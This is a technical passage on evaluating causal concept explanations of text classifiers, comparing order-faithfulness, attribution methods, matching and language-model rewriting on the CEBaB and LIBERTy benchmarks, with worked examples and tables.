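Order-faithfulness removes the units problem more completely because it compares only ranks. Ranking whole concepts suits attribution methods best, since it uses the size of effects and ignores their direction. ConceptSHAP still scored between 0.33 and 0.46, so units don't explain its poor results.

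Order-faithfulness is also flawed, because it counts ties as errors. This lowers LEACE's score, since LEACE gives the same estimate for both possible changes of a symptom. The effect is small, because with seven symptoms of three values each, a text has 14 possible changes, and two picked at random concern the same symptom only one time in 13.

Near-ties in the reference effects are a larger problem. Toker and colleagues measured how far each concept change moved a model's output by summing the absolute changes across classes. For Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews, the average was between 0.208 and 0.227 for all seven concepts. A ranking of effects this close is mostly noise, and exact matching put only 52% of the pairs in the right order.

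### A theorem about order

Gat and colleagues offer a theoretical reason to prefer counterfactual methods. Their theorem is about order-faithfulness for average effects, and it has two parts:

1. A method that uses approximated counterfactuals is order-faithful for every process that could have generated the data and every pair of concept changes.
2. Take any method whose scores depend only on the observed data, which Gat and colleagues call non-causal. For every data-generating process, a small modification of it, together with some classifier and some pair of changes, makes the method rank the pair wrongly.

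The proof of the second part adds a hidden confounder that reverses the order of two effects without changing the distribution of the texts. A non-causal method gets the same data with or without the confounder, so it returns the same ranking, which can't be correct in both cases.

The same logic applies to the 200 invented reviews, which involve no hidden variable. They are consistent with a food effect of 2 stars if service is a confounding concept and 2.6 stars if it is a mediator. Suppose ambiance is unrelated to the other concepts and adds 2.3 stars. It should rank first only if service is a confounding concept.

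| | Food | Ambiance | Ranked first |
|---|---|---|---|
| True effects, service a confounding concept | 2 | 2.3 | Ambiance |
| True effects, service a mediator | 2.6 | 2.3 | Food |
| Difference in means | 2.6 | 2.3 | Food |
| Matching on every other concept | 2 | 2.3 | Ambiance |

Matching on every other concept, regardless of the causal graph, therefore gets the order wrong when service is a mediator. Under the theorem's definition, this automatic matching is itself a non-causal method, because a causal method needs an analyst to supply causal assumptions, for example by choosing which concepts to match on. So the theorem doesn't favour matching as such over attribution.

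Attribution scores can also misrank concepts without any doubt about the graph. Suppose the classifier follows the rule

score = 1 + 3·food + 0.5·quiet

and ignores service. Praise for the service again appears in 80% of the good-food reviews and 20% of the bad-food ones, and half of each group describe a quiet room. Take a review that praises all three. If $\eta$ is the average score of reviews with the given concept values, the service gets a Shapley value of 0.45 stars, because praise for the service helps to predict the food. Quiet gets 0.25. ConceptSHAP would rank the service above the noise level, although changing the service has no effect on the score and changing the noise level moves it by half a star. Exact matching would return 0 and 0.5.

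The second part of the theorem shows that a bad case exists but doesn't establish how often one occurs, so we can't use it to predict how much worse attribution methods will do on a benchmark.

The first part holds because approximations that are right on average give the true average effect, and therefore the correct order of effects. It does not cover matches with systematic errors, such as those caused by wrong concept labels.

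Some bias is harmless, though. Write $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ for the true effects, with $\tau_1 > \tau_2$, and $b_1$ and $b_2$ for the biases. Matching keeps the order as long as

$$b_2 - b_1 < \tau_1 - \tau_2$$

For BERT, changing a concept from negative to positive raised the predicted rating by 1.90 stars for food, 1.42 for service, 1.27 for ambiance and 0.75 for noise. If matching overstated the effect of ambiance by 0.2 stars and got service right, it would rank ambiance above service. The same error on noise would still leave noise last.

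Rewriting by a language model also produces approximated counterfactuals, so the first part of the theorem covers it too. The guarantee depends on how good the approximations are, and rewriting had an average order-faithfulness of 0.49 on LIBERTy.

### Where matching loses to rewriting

On CEBaB, rewriting beat every matching method that Gat and colleagues tried, for all five classifiers and on all three distances. The error distances, averaged over classifiers and distances, were:

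| Method | One match or rewrite | Ten |
|---|---|---|
| T5, trained on CEBaB's human edits | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| ChatGPT, with three examples | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| ChatGPT, without examples | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Best matcher, with a learned similarity measure | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Exact matching | 0.58 | 0.49 |

Causal proxy models trained on human edits also did much better than matching there. On LIBERTy, however, matching did better than rewriting. Rewriting had an average error distance of 0.55, compared with 0.51 for the weakest matcher. It beat all the matchers in only one of the 15 combinations of task and model, GPT-4o on CV screening.

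Toker and colleagues attribute the reversal to the reference texts. In CEBaB, these come from human editors, and a language model imitates them well, especially when the text is short and simple. LIBERTy instead uses texts from a simulation that the rewriting model was never exposed to.

The results on CEBaB support this reading. The small T5 model, trained on edits by the same crowdworkers, was the best rewriter, ahead of the much larger ChatGPT. Telling Gemini which concepts were mediators didn't lower its error, so the explanation can't simply be that rewriters overlook mediators.

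A more specific account is possible, though nobody has tested it. A good rewrite keeps the original's wording, so it also keeps whatever made the classifier's output on the original unusual for its concept values. That helps only if the counterfactual text is unusual in the same way. Let $\rho$ be the correlation between the two departures from the average. Under the assumptions used earlier to compare the S-learner with matching, a perfect rewrite has a smaller error variance than the average of $K$ matches when

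$$\rho > \frac{1}{2} - \frac{1}{2K}$$

With one match, any positive correlation is enough, but with three, the number used on LIBERTy, the correlation must exceed one third. In CEBaB the reference text repeats much of the original word for word, so $\rho$ should be high. In LIBERTy, GPT-4o regenerates the whole text from the concept values, the template and the persona, so $\rho$ is probably lower.

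The figures for Llama-3.1 on the nurse interviews support the same conclusion. If every concept change shifts the output by about the same amount, much of that shift may come from GPT-4o's new wording rather than from the concept. A rewriter that changes one sentence won't reproduce the effect of that new wording.

LIBERTy may also favour matching for a reason unrelated to causality. GPT-4o wrote the originals, the reference counterfactuals and the candidate pool, while Gemini wrote the rewrites. A classifier trained on GPT-4o's prose may respond to Gemini's style as well as to the changed concept, and the response to style would count as an error only for the rewriting method.

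Toker and colleagues see the common source as a strength of matching, because the matches come from the same process as the texts to be explained. They are partly right, since an organisation's pool of old documents usually has the same source as its new ones. But real documents are seldom as uniform as LIBERTy's. Using GPT-4o for the rewriting, or filling the candidate pool with another model's texts, would show how much the common source matters.

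In a test where the pool differed from the texts to be explained, Gat and colleagues allowed each tweet only matches about other subjects, so a tweet about abortion might get a match about climate change. Averaged over one and ten matches or rewrites, the error distance was 0.39 for rewriting and 0.59 for the best matcher. However, GPT-4 wrote the reference texts and ChatGPT wrote the rewrites, so this time rewriting had the advantage of a related text generator.
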